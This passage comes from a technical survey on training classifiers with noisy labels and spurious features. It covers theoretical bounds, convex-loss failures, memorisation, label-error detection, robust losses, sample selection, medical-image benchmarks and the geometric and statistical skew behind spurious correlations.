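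The second term in each bound shrinks as the data set grows, but when the signal is weak, keeping the term constant takes $1/\kappa^2$ times as many examples. For two classes with 40% symmetric noise, that is 25 times as many. Zhu and colleagues ran logistic regression on 400 points from two overlapping clusters. Average test accuracy fell only from 92.1% without noise to 89.2% at 40% noise. At 45% noise, accuracy in individual runs ranged from 60% to 93%. The noise had not changed the best classifier, but 400 examples were sometimes too few to find it.

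The first term remains however much noisy data is available. To prove the lower bound, Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem in which annotators record class 1 for a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, whatever the true class is. Those labels contain no information about the true class, so any method can only guess among the $K$ classes on these inputs, and it will be wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$. With ten classes and $\varepsilon=10\%$, no method can guarantee an excess error below 9 points, and the corresponding term for ERM is 10 points.

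Inputs with a weak but positive signal can be learned given enough data. Under a further assumption that limits how common these inputs are, the term that remains for ERM is exactly the share of inputs whose most likely noisy label differs from their most likely clean label. This share can differ greatly between data sets with the same number of wrong labels. Suppose 40% of labels are wrong in a ten-class problem where each image has one true class. The share is zero if the errors are symmetric and affect all images alike, but 40% if annotators always give the same wrong label to the same 40% of images.

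The lower bound describes the worst case. A method can do better on a particular problem if it uses other information, such as some trusted labels or knowledge of which classes annotators confuse.

### Convex losses

Minimising the zero-one loss directly is usually too hard, so training generally minimises a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the model's score multiplied by the label, $+1$ or $-1$. Many of these substitutes are convex, which prevents an optimiser from getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

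This change can remove the tolerance to symmetric noise. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) studied a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic and exponential losses. For any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and 50%, they constructed a small data set that a linear model can separate perfectly, but where minimising the loss on noisy labels gives a model with 50% accuracy on the true labels. Their result concerns boosting, which builds a model by adding up many simple ones, and they showed that neither early stopping nor a limit on the weights prevents the failure.

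A numerical version of their data set shows how this happens. It has one example at $(1,0)$, one at $(0.05,0.25)$ and two at $(0.05,-0.05)$, all truly labelled $+1$. The model predicts the sign of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with no constant term, so the weights $(1,0)$ classify every example correctly. With 10% of the labels flipped at every point, logistic regression gives weights of about $(2.9,3.5)$. The score at $(0.05,-0.05)$ is then about $-0.03$, so the model misclassifies the two examples there, which are half the data set.

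With the flipped labels, a very high score at $(1,0)$ incurs a large loss, which keeps $w_1$ near 3. If $w_2$ were zero, the other points would score only about 0.15, far below the 2.2 at which logistic regression predicts a probability of 90%. Increasing $w_2$ raises the score at $(0.05,0.25)$ five times as fast as it lowers the score at $(0.05,-0.05)$, so the total loss falls even as the two examples at $(0.05,-0.05)$ become misclassified.

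This is consistent with the tolerance result, because most of the recorded labels at each point are correct and ERM with zero-one loss would find a perfect classifier. Logistic regression instead penalises any departure from the recorded probability of 90% at each of the three points, and no linear model without a constant can match it at all three. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, showed that boosting with convex losses finds the best classifier on this data, at any symmetric noise level below 50%, if it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers instead of linear ones. They attribute the failure to the linear family, but warn against blaming any one component entirely.

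Choosing a loss only for its tolerance to noise can produce an inaccurate classifier. Symmetric noise does not change the linear classifier that minimises the "unhinged" loss, $1-z$, when the weights have bounded length. But Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, constructed a separable data set on which this classifier is wrong half the time even with perfect labels. They also note that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

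### Memorisation of wrong labels

Large neural networks are flexible enough to avoid the problem of the linear family, but this flexibility also means that the upper bound guarantees nothing useful, for the same reason as the standard generalisation bound. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this flexibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, and standard networks trained with unchanged settings fitted the random labels perfectly. In a second experiment, test error approached 90%, the level of random guessing, as the share of random labels approached 100%.

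*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that this result rules out one way of reconciling such networks with classical theory, which is to suppose that they in effect choose from a simple family. If they did, their training error on random labels would have been high.

A network can do badly even when the noise leaves the best classifier unchanged. In *Drainage*, Taha, Montavon and Körber (2025) changed 45% of the labels in each of CIFAR-100's 100 classes to one related class. The true class was still the most common label, at 55%, but an ordinary network's accuracy on clean test images fell from 70.1% to 34.8%. Training on the same data with a loss they had designed for noisy labels gave 52.7%, which suggests that much of the damage came from how the ordinary network was fitted.

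Networks take time to memorise wrong labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) compared training on real and noisy data and found that networks learned simple patterns shared by many examples first. It also found that some forms of regularisation hindered memorisation without preventing the networks from learning real data. The small MNIST network described earlier made only ten passes through its training data, which probably helped it tolerate so much noise.

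A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), attributes the order in which networks learn correct and wrong labels to the way updates add up. Suppose 100 similar photographs of cats include 60 labelled "cat" and 40 with wrong labels spread over nine other classes. Early in training, the network responds to all of them in much the same way, so the updates from the 60 correct labels reinforce one another, while those from the wrong labels are split among nine directions, with about four examples each. Once the network predicts "cat" with confidence, the 60 correct examples contribute little to the loss, and the network can reduce it further mainly by learning details that distinguish the 40 mislabelled images. If all 40 were blurred and labelled "dog", their updates would reinforce one another too, and the network could learn early to classify blurred cats as dogs.

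This account is plausible but incomplete. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that Arpit and colleagues observed the effect but did not rigorously explain it, and that theorists understand the order of learning better in simplified linear networks.

### Frozen features

If the harm comes from memorisation, a model with less freedom to memorise should tolerate more noise. To test this, Zhu and colleagues extracted features from each image with a network pretrained without the noisy labels. They kept these features fixed and fitted logistic regression to the noisy labels as if they were correct, choosing its settings by cross-validation on the same labels.

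Their main test used features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, on CIFAR-N, the CIFAR photographs with labels from human annotators. In the "Worst" set for CIFAR-10, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. The table compares their results with those of ProMix, the best specialised method in their comparison on both the "Worst" set and CIFAR-100N, and with those of the ordinary networks of Taha and colleagues. Taha and colleagues report a noise level of 40.2% for CIFAR-100N as well.

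| Model trained on the noisy labels | CIFAR-10N "Worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained from scratch | 76.93% | 48.17% |
| ProMix | 96.34% | 73.79% |
| Logistic regression on raw pixels | 38.43% | 16.61% |
| Logistic regression on features learned from unlabelled CIFAR images | 87.84% | 57.95% |
| Logistic regression on features learned from labelled ImageNet photographs | 85.32% | 62.89% |
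| Logistic regression on DINOv2 features | 95.71% | 83.17% |

DINOv2 learned from far more images than CIFAR contains, so the lead of more than 9 points on CIFAR-100N is not a fair measure of what ignoring the noise achieves. Features learned from CIFAR images alone did better than the ordinary networks but worse than all four specialised methods on both sets. Wrong labels also reduced accuracy when the features were good. With clean labels, logistic regression on DINOv2 features reached 99.25% on CIFAR-10 and 92.85% on CIFAR-100, and with the wrong labels its accuracy was 3.5 and 9.7 points lower.

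The stronger evidence for the memorisation account comes from unfreezing the features. Zhu and colleagues fitted the linear classifier to features from a smaller version of DINOv2, then trained the whole network further on the same labels. This raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean CIFAR-10 labels, but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the "Worst" labels. Further training can still help when some labels are wrong, as it did with the mildest set of human labels, where it raised the ImageNet network's accuracy from 89.2% to 92.0%.

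Logistic regression on frozen features fits a linear model with a convex loss, the combination that fails in Long and Servedio's example. It did not collapse here, probably because DINOv2 features are rich enough for a linear model to approximate the recorded probabilities. Replacing the logistic loss with the sigmoid loss, which tolerates noise better, raised accuracy on "Worst" to 96.66%, slightly above ProMix, but lowered it on CIFAR-100N to 82.03%.

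The kind of noise mattered much more than this choice of loss. Zhu and colleagues also added artificial errors to CIFAR-10 and fitted the same kind of classifier:

| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy, symmetric noise | Accuracy, instance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.27% | 99.11% |
| 30% | 99.14% | 98.20% |
| 40% | 99.10% | 93.35% |
| 50% | 99.11% | 74.67% |
| 80% | 95.50% | not tested |
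| 90% | 10.13% | not tested |

The human errors in "Worst" fall between the two columns. With 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 95.71%, about the same as with 80% symmetric noise. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the noisy and clean majorities disagree on at most 4% of these images, which would account for the loss. But this estimate comes from comparing classifiers trained on the same features with clean and noisy labels, so it is not independent evidence. A firmer estimate would need several independent labels per image, to show directly where annotators tend to agree on a wrong answer.

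## Finding, correcting and training around wrong labels

Carefully relabelling a few hundred examples shows how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. One can either find and correct the wrong labels, or leave them in and choose a training method that limits their influence. Detection is the better place to start, because every later model can use the corrected data set and several of the training methods need an estimate of the noise rate.

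### Confident learning

A classifier trained on noisy labels will often contradict the wrong ones, so its predictions can help to find them. The simplest rule is to flag every example whose predicted class differs from its recorded class, but this can flag too many examples if the classifier is usually unsure about some classes. Confident learning, a standard detection method, therefore gives each class its own threshold. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe several versions of this procedure:

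1. Split the data into parts. Predict the class probabilities for each part with a model trained on the others, so that the model cannot have memorised the labels it is checking.
2. For each class, take the examples recorded as that class and average their predicted probabilities for it. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Give each example a confident label, which is the class whose predicted probability reaches its threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable. If none does, leave the example out of the count.
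4. Count the examples by recorded label and confident label. Scale the counts for each recorded label so that they add up to the number of examples with that label.
5. Read off the estimated number of errors of each kind, and flag that many examples, starting with those whose recorded label the model contradicts most strongly.

Here are eight invented photographs:

| Photograph | Recorded label | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Confident label |
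|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | Cat |
| B | Cat | 0.75 | 0.25 | Cat |
| C | Cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | Cat |
| D | Cat | 0.35 | 0.65 | None |
| E | Dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | Dog |
| F | Dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | Dog |
| G | Dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | Dog |
| H | Dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | Cat |

The threshold for "cat" is the average of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.35, which is 0.65. For "dog" it is 0.70. Photograph H is recorded as a dog but gets the confident label "cat". Photograph D reaches neither threshold. The simple rule would have flagged D as well, although its dog probability of 0.65 is low for this model.

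Three of the recorded cats have the confident label "cat" and none has "dog". Scaling 3 and 0 to a total of four gives 4 and 0. Of the recorded dogs, one has the confident label "cat" and three have "dog", which already add up to four. The method therefore estimates that one of the eight labels is wrong, a cat recorded as a dog, and flags H. It also estimates the noise in each class, with one of five true cats (20%) labelled "dog" and all three true dogs labelled correctly.

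### How many wrong labels detection finds

Pickler and colleagues compared confident learning with many other detection methods, which they break down into three choices:

- **Gathering:** whether the model that scores an example has trained on it (in-sample) or not (out-of-sample).
- **Disagreement:** how to measure the conflict between prediction and label.
- **Aggregation:** whether to use only the last epoch (pass through the training data) or to average over all of them.

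The measure of disagreement matters because a low probability for the recorded class can have two causes. Suppose a model gives the recorded class a probability of 0.3. If one rival class has the other 0.7, the label is probably wrong. If seven rivals have 0.1 each, the image is probably just difficult. Cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the recorded class, is 1.20 in both cases. The margin, the log-probability of the strongest rival minus that of the recorded class, is $+0.85$ in the first case and $-1.10$ in the second.

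In the benchmark, each method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that some of the methods missed. "Paired" noise means that all mislabelled examples of a class have the same wrong label. Clothing1M and Food-101N are photo datasets with real label errors.

| Detection method | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 20% paired | CIFAR-10N "Worst" | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
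|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy at the last epoch | 9.0 | 13.3 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Margin of the average probabilities | 7.2 | 6.1 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Confident learning, errors counted by class | 9.3 | 33.1 | 16.5 | 38.4 | 44.7 |
| Confident learning, errors counted by pair of classes | 15.0 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 38.3 | 60.1 |

Pickler and colleagues' own proposal, the margin of the average probabilities, was at or near the top in most of their 17 settings. Confident learning normally sets the number of examples to flag, so fixing that number could put it at a disadvantage. They therefore repeated the comparison using the number it set, and the margin still missed fewer errors on all the image sets. The margin also takes less compute, since it needs one training run, whereas out-of-sample methods need one for each part of the data. Scoring examples out of sample helped some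 single-epoch methods when the network had memorised its labels, but averaging over epochs helped more.

Detecting wrong labels works only where the correct labels form a recognisable pattern. One class in the tested part of Clothing1M has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most methods did no better on it than picking examples at random.

In a set of 50,000 photographs with the error rate of "Worst", 40.2%, reviewers who check and relabel the 20,105 photographs with the highest margins would leave about 2,535 wrong labels, or 5.1% of the total. If they checked the same number at random, 24% of the labels would still be wrong. Pickler and colleagues assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers mislabel 5% of what they check, the remaining error rate is about 7%.

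### Correction with a transition matrix

If the pattern of errors is known, training can allow for it without identifying a single wrong label. The network still predicts a probability $\hat p_i(x)$ for each true class. Before computing the loss, the trainer uses the noise transition matrix $E$ to turn these into probabilities for the recorded label:

$$\hat p(\tilde y=j\mid x)=\sum_i \hat p_i(x)\,E_{ij},\qquad \text{loss}=-\ln \hat p(\tilde y\mid x).$$

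The counts from the eight photographs give the following matrix, with true cats in the top row, true dogs in the bottom row and recorded labels in the same order across the columns:

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The blurred photograph from the previous section is a cat with probability 0.55. Annotators label similar photographs as cats 44% of the time, so a network trained without the correction learns to predict "dog". With the correction, the loss is lowest when $0.8\,\hat p_{\text{cat}}=0.44$, so the network learns the right probability, 0.55, and predicts "cat". In deployment, the user drops the matrix and reads the network's own output.

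This method needs the whole matrix, not just the overall noise rate, and with 100 classes the matrix contains 9,900 error rates. Researchers can estimate them from a relabelled sample, with confident learning, or during training. A wrong matrix creates new errors. If the trainer believes that annotators mislabel 40% of cats when the true figure is 20%, a photograph with a 40% chance of being a cat gets a predicted chance of 53%. A single matrix also cannot describe instance-dependent noise.

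The correction does not prevent memorisation either. If a clear photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", predicting "cat" gives a loss of $-\ln 0.2=1.6$ under the matrix above, while predicting "dog" gives a loss of zero. A network flexible enough to treat that photograph as an exception can still lower its training loss by predicting "dog".

### Robust losses

Cross-entropy grows without limit as the predicted probability $p$ of the recorded class approaches zero. A mislabelled example can therefore have a large effect on the weights just when the network's prediction is right. Robust losses reduce this effect. A common one is generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

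$$\ell_q(p)=\frac{1-p^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

When $q$ is close to 0, this loss is nearly the same as cross-entropy. At $q=0.7$, the value that Taha and colleagues used, an example with $p=0.01$ has a loss of 1.4 instead of 4.6. The gradient is $p^q$ times the cross-entropy gradient, so it is 4% as large at $p=0.01$ and 93% as large at $p=0.9$. Correctly labelled but difficult examples also lose influence, so the network may learn rare or unusual cases more slowly.

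Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds a second term to cross-entropy that swaps the roles of prediction and label. Taha and colleagues' own loss, called Drainage, gives the network an extra output for examples that do not fit their recorded class. If $p_t$ is the probability of the recorded class, $p_d$ that of the extra output and $p_o$ the total for all other classes, the loss is

$$\ln\Big(1+\alpha\,\frac{p_d+p_o}{p_t}+\beta\,\frac{p_o}{p_d}\Big).$$

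With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $p_t=0.1$, moving a probability of 0.7 from the other classes to the extra output lowers the loss from 2.9 to 2.3. The network can therefore reduce the loss on a cat mislabelled as a dog without learning to predict "dog".

None of these losses needs the noise rate, but each has settings such as $q$ whose best values depend on the data. Taha and colleagues report these test accuracies, in per cent:

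| Loss | CIFAR-10, no added noise | CIFAR-10, 40% of labels changed in four classes | CIFAR-10N "Worst" | CIFAR-100N | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.2 | 82.5 | 76.9 | 48.2 | 67.9 |
| GCE | 91.0 | 80.6 | 81.7 | 51.2 | 68.1 |
| SCE | 91.4 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 48.5 | 68.0 |
| Drainage | 91.3 | 84.7 | 79.9 | 57.8 | 70.4 |

Robust losses do not reliably beat cross-entropy. In the second column, cross-entropy beat all five older robust losses that Taha and colleagues tried. Drainage has the best record, but Taha and colleagues tuned it themselves and took most settings for the other losses from earlier papers.

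### Selecting and reusing examples

Because networks learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, examples with a small loss early in training are more likely to have correct labels. Co-teaching trains two networks at once and uses this to choose their training examples. In each batch, each network ranks the examples by loss, and the other network trains only on those with the smallest losses. With a noise rate of 20% and batches of 128, each network passes about 102 examples to the other. This exchange makes each network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

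Co-teaching needs the noise rate to decide how many examples to keep. If the true rate is 20% and the user assumes 40%, the method drops at least a quarter of the correctly labelled examples. If the user assumes 10%, at least 11% of the examples it keeps have wrong labels.

DivideMix also trains two networks but does not need the noise rate. After each epoch it fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses and treats the labels of examples under the curve with the lower average loss as probably correct. It discards the other labels but keeps their images, which it relabels with the networks' own predictions. Training on labelled and unlabelled examples together in this way is called semi-supervised learning. DivideMix wastes less data than Co-teaching, but it relies on correct and wrong labels having clearly different losses.

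### Ten methods on medical images

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from everyday photographs. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested them on medical images in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. Their benchmark, LNMBench, compares ten methods with plain cross-entropy training on seven data sets and covers symmetric noise, instance-dependent noise and real clinical errors. To imitate human mistakes, they trained a classifier on clean labels and drew each wrong label in proportion to the probability the classifier gave it.

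They report three accuracies for each run, all measured on the test set. The peak is the best accuracy at any epoch, and identifying it requires clean test labels. The selected accuracy comes from the epoch that did best on noisy validation labels. The final accuracy is the average over the last five epochs.

Plain training on PathMNIST, a nine-class set of tissue images from colorectal cancer, peaked at 93.8% with 50% symmetric noise but ended at 52.3%. The two transition-matrix methods ended at 52.4% and 56.9%, SCE at 58.8% and Co-teaching at 82.8%. Every method failed with 90% symmetric noise, which was unavoidable because the limit for nine classes is 88.9%.

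The next table gives final accuracies, in per cent, under instance-dependent noise. DermaMNIST contains images of skin lesions in seven classes, one of which is much larger than the rest, and OrganCMNIST contains CT images of organs.

| Method | Approach | PathMNIST, 50% | DermaMNIST, 20% | DermaMNIST, 50% | OrganCMNIST, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Cross-entropy | 56.5 | 80.0 | 55.4 | 65.8 |
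| T-Revision | Transition matrix | 53.1 | 72.5 | 17.6 | 60.6 |
| VolMinNet | Transition matrix | 54.0 | 71.2 | 38.1 | 63.5 |
| SCE | Robust loss | 56.2 | 77.4 | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| CDR | Limits updates to weights that fit noise | 59.1 | 82.0 | 57.8 | 68.0 |
| Co-teaching | Small-loss selection | 86.5 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| Co-teaching+ | Selection where two networks disagree | 66.1 | 66.9 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
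| CoDis | Selection where two networks differ most | 86.1 | 72.8 | 61.3 | 80.5 |
| JoCoR | Selection with two networks trained to agree | 54.5 | 71.8 | 53.7 | 63.8 |
| DISC | Semi-supervised, with relabelling | 82.1 | 79.5 | 68.2 | 80.6 |
| DivideMix | Semi-supervised | 82.4 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 76.8 |

When half the labels were wrong, Co-teaching, CoDis and the semi-supervised methods did much better than plain training. But the benchmark helped the selection methods by giving them the true noise rate, which users seldom have.

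With 20% noise on DermaMNIST, however, all the selection and semi-supervised methods did worse than plain training. Co-teaching dropped every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero. The network had not yet learned these classes, so their correct labels had larger losses than most wrong labels in other classes. At 50% noise, DISC, CoDis and Co-teaching had higher overall accuracy than plain training, but they did worse in most classes and better mainly in the largest.

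To check that class imbalance was responsible, Ma and colleagues removed images from PathMNIST until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. On the original set with 20% noise, DISC and Co-teaching beat plain training in every class. On the imbalanced set, they still had higher overall accuracy than plain training but did worse on the rare classes. CDR, which drops no examples, beat plain training in every class on both sets.

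### Early stopping

The gap between 93.8% and 52.3% on PathMNIST suggests that stopping training before the network memorises the wrong labels could be a much simpler remedy. Early stopping measures accuracy on a validation set after each epoch and keeps the model from the epoch with the highest accuracy. It doesn't require knowing the noise rate or training a second network.

If the validation labels are noisy too, whether they can still identify a good epoch depends on the kind of noise. Under symmetric noise, they can, because the formula that turns true class probabilities into recorded ones also turns true accuracy into the expected accuracy on noisy labels. With nine classes and 50% noise, true accuracies of 93.8% and 52.3% appear as 47.3% and 29.1%, which are far too low but in the right order. The PathMNIST results agree with this, as plain training had a selected accuracy of 93.0%,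 less than a point below its peak.

Instance-dependent errors can change how models rank on noisy validation labels. If annotators label blurred cats as dogs in both the training and validation sets, a network scores higher on validation once it has learned to repeat the mistake. On BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, with 50% instance-dependent noise, SCE peaked at 86.8% accuracy, but selecting a model with the noisy validation labels gave 76.2%. This was still far better than the 51.0% at the end of training. A user who can get only a few hundred clean labels could use them for validation, since they are enough to detect large drops in accuracy, though not small differences between neighbouring epochs.

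### Results on clinical label errors

Three of the data sets in LNMBench have label errors that arose in practice. DRTiD contains retinal photographs that community health workers graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-grade scale, and its reference labels are an expert consensus. Kaggle DR+ uses the same scale, with reference labels from ophthalmologists. In CheXpert, software extracted the training labels for chest X-rays from written reports, and eight radiologists labelled the test set. Each table cell gives the selected accuracy and then the final accuracy, in per cent.

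| Method | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 59.4 / 46.4 | 67.2 / 65.6 | 34.3 / 37.1 |
| T-Revision | 53.6 / 40.2 | 58.2 / 57.8 | 35.8 / 33.6 |
| VolMinNet | 47.7 / 47.5 | 57.4 / 54.2 | 39.4 / 28.6 |
| SCE | 55.1 / 56.0 | 65.5 / 65.9 | 38.2 / 40.5 |
| CDR | 52.6 / 50.8 | 67.5 / 67.9 | 35.8 / 38.0 |
| Co-teaching | 36.9 / 38.3 | 62.8 / 62.4 | 35.8 / 35.3 |
| Co-teaching+ | 45.2 / 46.8 | 53.3 / 51.5 | 27.3 / 19.7 |
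| CoDis | 42.6 / 41.8 | 51.0 / 52.1 | 36.0 / 34.3 |
| JoCoR | 44.3 / 41.3 | 62.4 / 63.1 | 33.9 / 35.0 |
| DISC | 44.3 / 45.2 | 53.9 / 54.0 | 33.6 / 31.4 |
| DivideMix | 52.7 / 41.1 | 67.4 / 54.0 | 33.6 / 21.2 |
| DISC, modified | 58.2 / 57.2 | 68.9 / 68.5 | 41.2 / 40.7 |

The methods that did best on artificial noise did badly here. Only SCE and CDR had higher final accuracy than plain training on all three sets. (Ma and colleagues write that only SCE beat plain training on DRTiD, but by their figures four methods did.) DISC was accurate almost only on healthy eyes in the two retinal sets, and Co-teaching misclassified every image in the two most severe grades on DRTiD. This resembles the failure on DermaMNIST, so class imbalance is a likely cause, though perhaps not the only one.

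Plain training with early stopping reached 59.4% on DRTiD, higher than any of the ten methods with the same stopping rule. But on CheXpert, using noisy validation labels to choose when to stop plain training gave a model 2.8 points worse than the one at the end of training.

The last row shows DISC with three changes by Ma and colleagues, including separate selection thresholds for common and rare classes. This version had the highest final accuracy on all three sets, but it beat the better of SCE and CDR by at most 1.2 points, and Ma and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal.

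Plain training is also a strong baseline when a model has to outline organs or tumours. In *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026) tested four methods designed for label noise on six data sets. They used federated training, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging images. Two of the four methods ranked below the ordinary procedure, which averages the hospitals' models. FedSelect, the best method overall, also beat averaging on one set of MR scans when every label was clean, so part of its advantage may be unrelated to label noise.

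### The cost of new labels

Pickler and colleagues give no costs for relabelling. They found only one earlier systematic comparison of detection methods, and it compared relabelling with buying new examples, not with a training method.

The results for "Worst" allow a rough comparison between changing the loss function and relabelling. Switching from cross-entropy to GCE raised the accuracy of Taha and colleagues' network from 76.9% to 81.7% and required no new labels. Checking 20,105 of the 50,000 labels would take about 56 hours at ten seconds each and leave about 5% of them wrong. The same network reached 92.2% with clean labels and 85.0% with 20% instance-dependent noise, so relabelling would probably bring its accuracy between those two figures. ProMix, the specialised method from the previous section, reached 96.3% on the "Worst" labels with a different network, so a good training method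 may make relabelling unnecessary on photographs like these.

On DRTiD, none of the ten methods improved on plain training with early stopping, which makes relabelling more attractive. The training set has only 1,600 images, so an expert who spent two minutes on each could regrade them all in about 53 hours. An expert with less time could start with the images that a detection method ranks as most suspicious, but should take some from every grade, because the top of a single ranking may be mostly correctly labelled images from the rare grades.

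## Why training relies on spurious features

Even with undisputed labels, ERM can learn a rule based on a spurious feature. Sometimes the training objective rewards that rule, and more data only reinforces it. It is harder to explain why networks also use a spurious feature when the core feature alone would classify every training example correctly.

### Coloured MNIST

Coloured MNIST is a version of the MNIST digits that Arjovsky and colleagues designed to make ERM fail. They built it for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which proposed a training method of that name. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and digits 5 to 9 the other. They flipped a random 25% of the labels, in the test set too, and treated the results as the true labels. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour usually matches the label in the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which uses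 the same data, describes two training sets of 30,000 images each. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one set and 80% of the other, or 85% of the two combined, but in only 10% of the test set.

| Rule | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% |
| Follow colour | 85% | 10% |

Using both features does not change the outcome. In training, colour is right and shape wrong in $0.85\times0.25=21.25\%$ of images, while shape is right and colour wrong in $0.15\times0.75=11.25\%$. Colour is therefore right in 65% of the images where the two disagree, so the rule with the fewest training errors follows colour on every image. In the test set, only colour is right in 2.5% of images and only shape is right in 67.5%, so shape is right in 96% of the images where the two disagree.

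This is a failure of the objective, because ERM would still predict from colour even with unlimited data. It would switch to shape only if colour agreed with the label in fewer than 75% of the training images. The shift is a concept shift, because the same image has different label probabilities in training and in the test. A 7 in the colour that usually goes with its class has a 94% chance of belonging to that class in training and a 25% chance in the test.

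Ignoring colour would lower accuracy by 10 points on new data from the training distribution. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regularised linear regression, where relying on a spurious feature can reduce the loss on such data.

### Geometric skew

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so a model can classify the images without using the background. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses deliberately easy tasks to study why models still learn to use such spurious features. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label, a linear model can use it, and the spurious feature has only two values.

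After a linear model has classified every training example correctly, it can still reduce the logistic loss by increasing its weights, so training keeps increasing them. The direction of the weights slowly approaches that of the max-margin classifier. An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label, and the max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

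Here is a small invented example. The core feature measures how much a bird looks like a waterbird, and the background is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. Among the waterbirds, the example on water with the lowest core value has 0.5, and the one on land with the lowest value has 2. Landbirds are the mirror image. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 2, because $2\times0.5=1$. But a core weight of 0.8 and a background weight of 0.6 also work:

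$$0.8\times0.5+0.6=1,\qquad 0.8\times2-0.6=1.$$

Using the background lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 1, so the max-margin classifier uses it. A new waterbird on land with a core value of 0.5 gets a score of $-0.2$, and the model classifies it as a landbird. If the training set had contained such a bird, the max-margin weights would have been 2 on the core feature and 0 on the background.

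Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. It arises because a small group seldom includes the hardest cases. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that fitting more examples takes larger weights. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but did not prove it. Let $r$ be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the data. If the spurious feature is $\pm1$, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies, apart from small corrections,

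$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\text{spurious}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{r}-1.$$

At $r=0.04$ the weight is at least 0.6, and at $r=1$ it is zero. In the bird example $r$ is 0.25, which guarantees only that the weight is between 0 and 3.

They also tested the idea on neural networks. They added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 photographs, matching the colour to the class in half of the training images and choosing it at random in the rest. Once the colours no longer matched the classes, a standard network's accuracy fell by about 10 points or more. In another test, they tinted nearly all training photographs of cats and dogs blue and about 20 of them green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy on all-green test photographs fell by about 20 points or more. Checking for a correlation between colour and label would not have revealed this failure, but measuring accuracy separately for each colour would have.

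### Statistical skew

Now suppose that the core feature is exactly $+1$ for every waterbird and $-1$ for every landbird, and that the background matches the label in a share $p$ of examples. No group contains harder cases than another, so the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but training still puts weight on it. At the start, both weights are zero, so every example influences the update equally. Every example pushes the core weight up, but only those with a matching background push the background weight up, and the rest push it down. With $p=0.9$, the background weight initially grows $0.9-0.1=0.8$ times as fast as the core weight.

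As margins grow, the gradients shrink, and the correction becomes extremely slow. For the exponential loss $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the margin, and very small steps, the ratio of the two weights after training time $t$ is

$$\frac{w_{\text{spurious}}}{w_{\text{core}}}=\frac{\ln(2pt+1)-\ln(2(1-p)t+1)}{\ln(2pt+1)+\ln(2(1-p)t+1)}.$$

With $p=0.9$, it is 0.26 at $t=100$, 0.13 at $t=10{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The logistic loss behaves similarly. In this example the model still classifies all four groups correctly, but it would fail on birds with very weak core features or unusually vivid backgrounds.

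Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew, and they separated it from the geometric kind experimentally. They made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a spurious feature that conflicted with it, so both groups contained the same images. They then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every conflicting copy. Duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, but networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust to changes in the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

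### Learning speed

The factor $2p-1$, which was 0.8 in that example, also appears in a model of neural network training by Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a paper about selecting training subsets. Let $a$ be the share of examples in the majority, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features. The network learns the spurious feature first if

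$$\beta_s(2a-1)>\beta_c.$$

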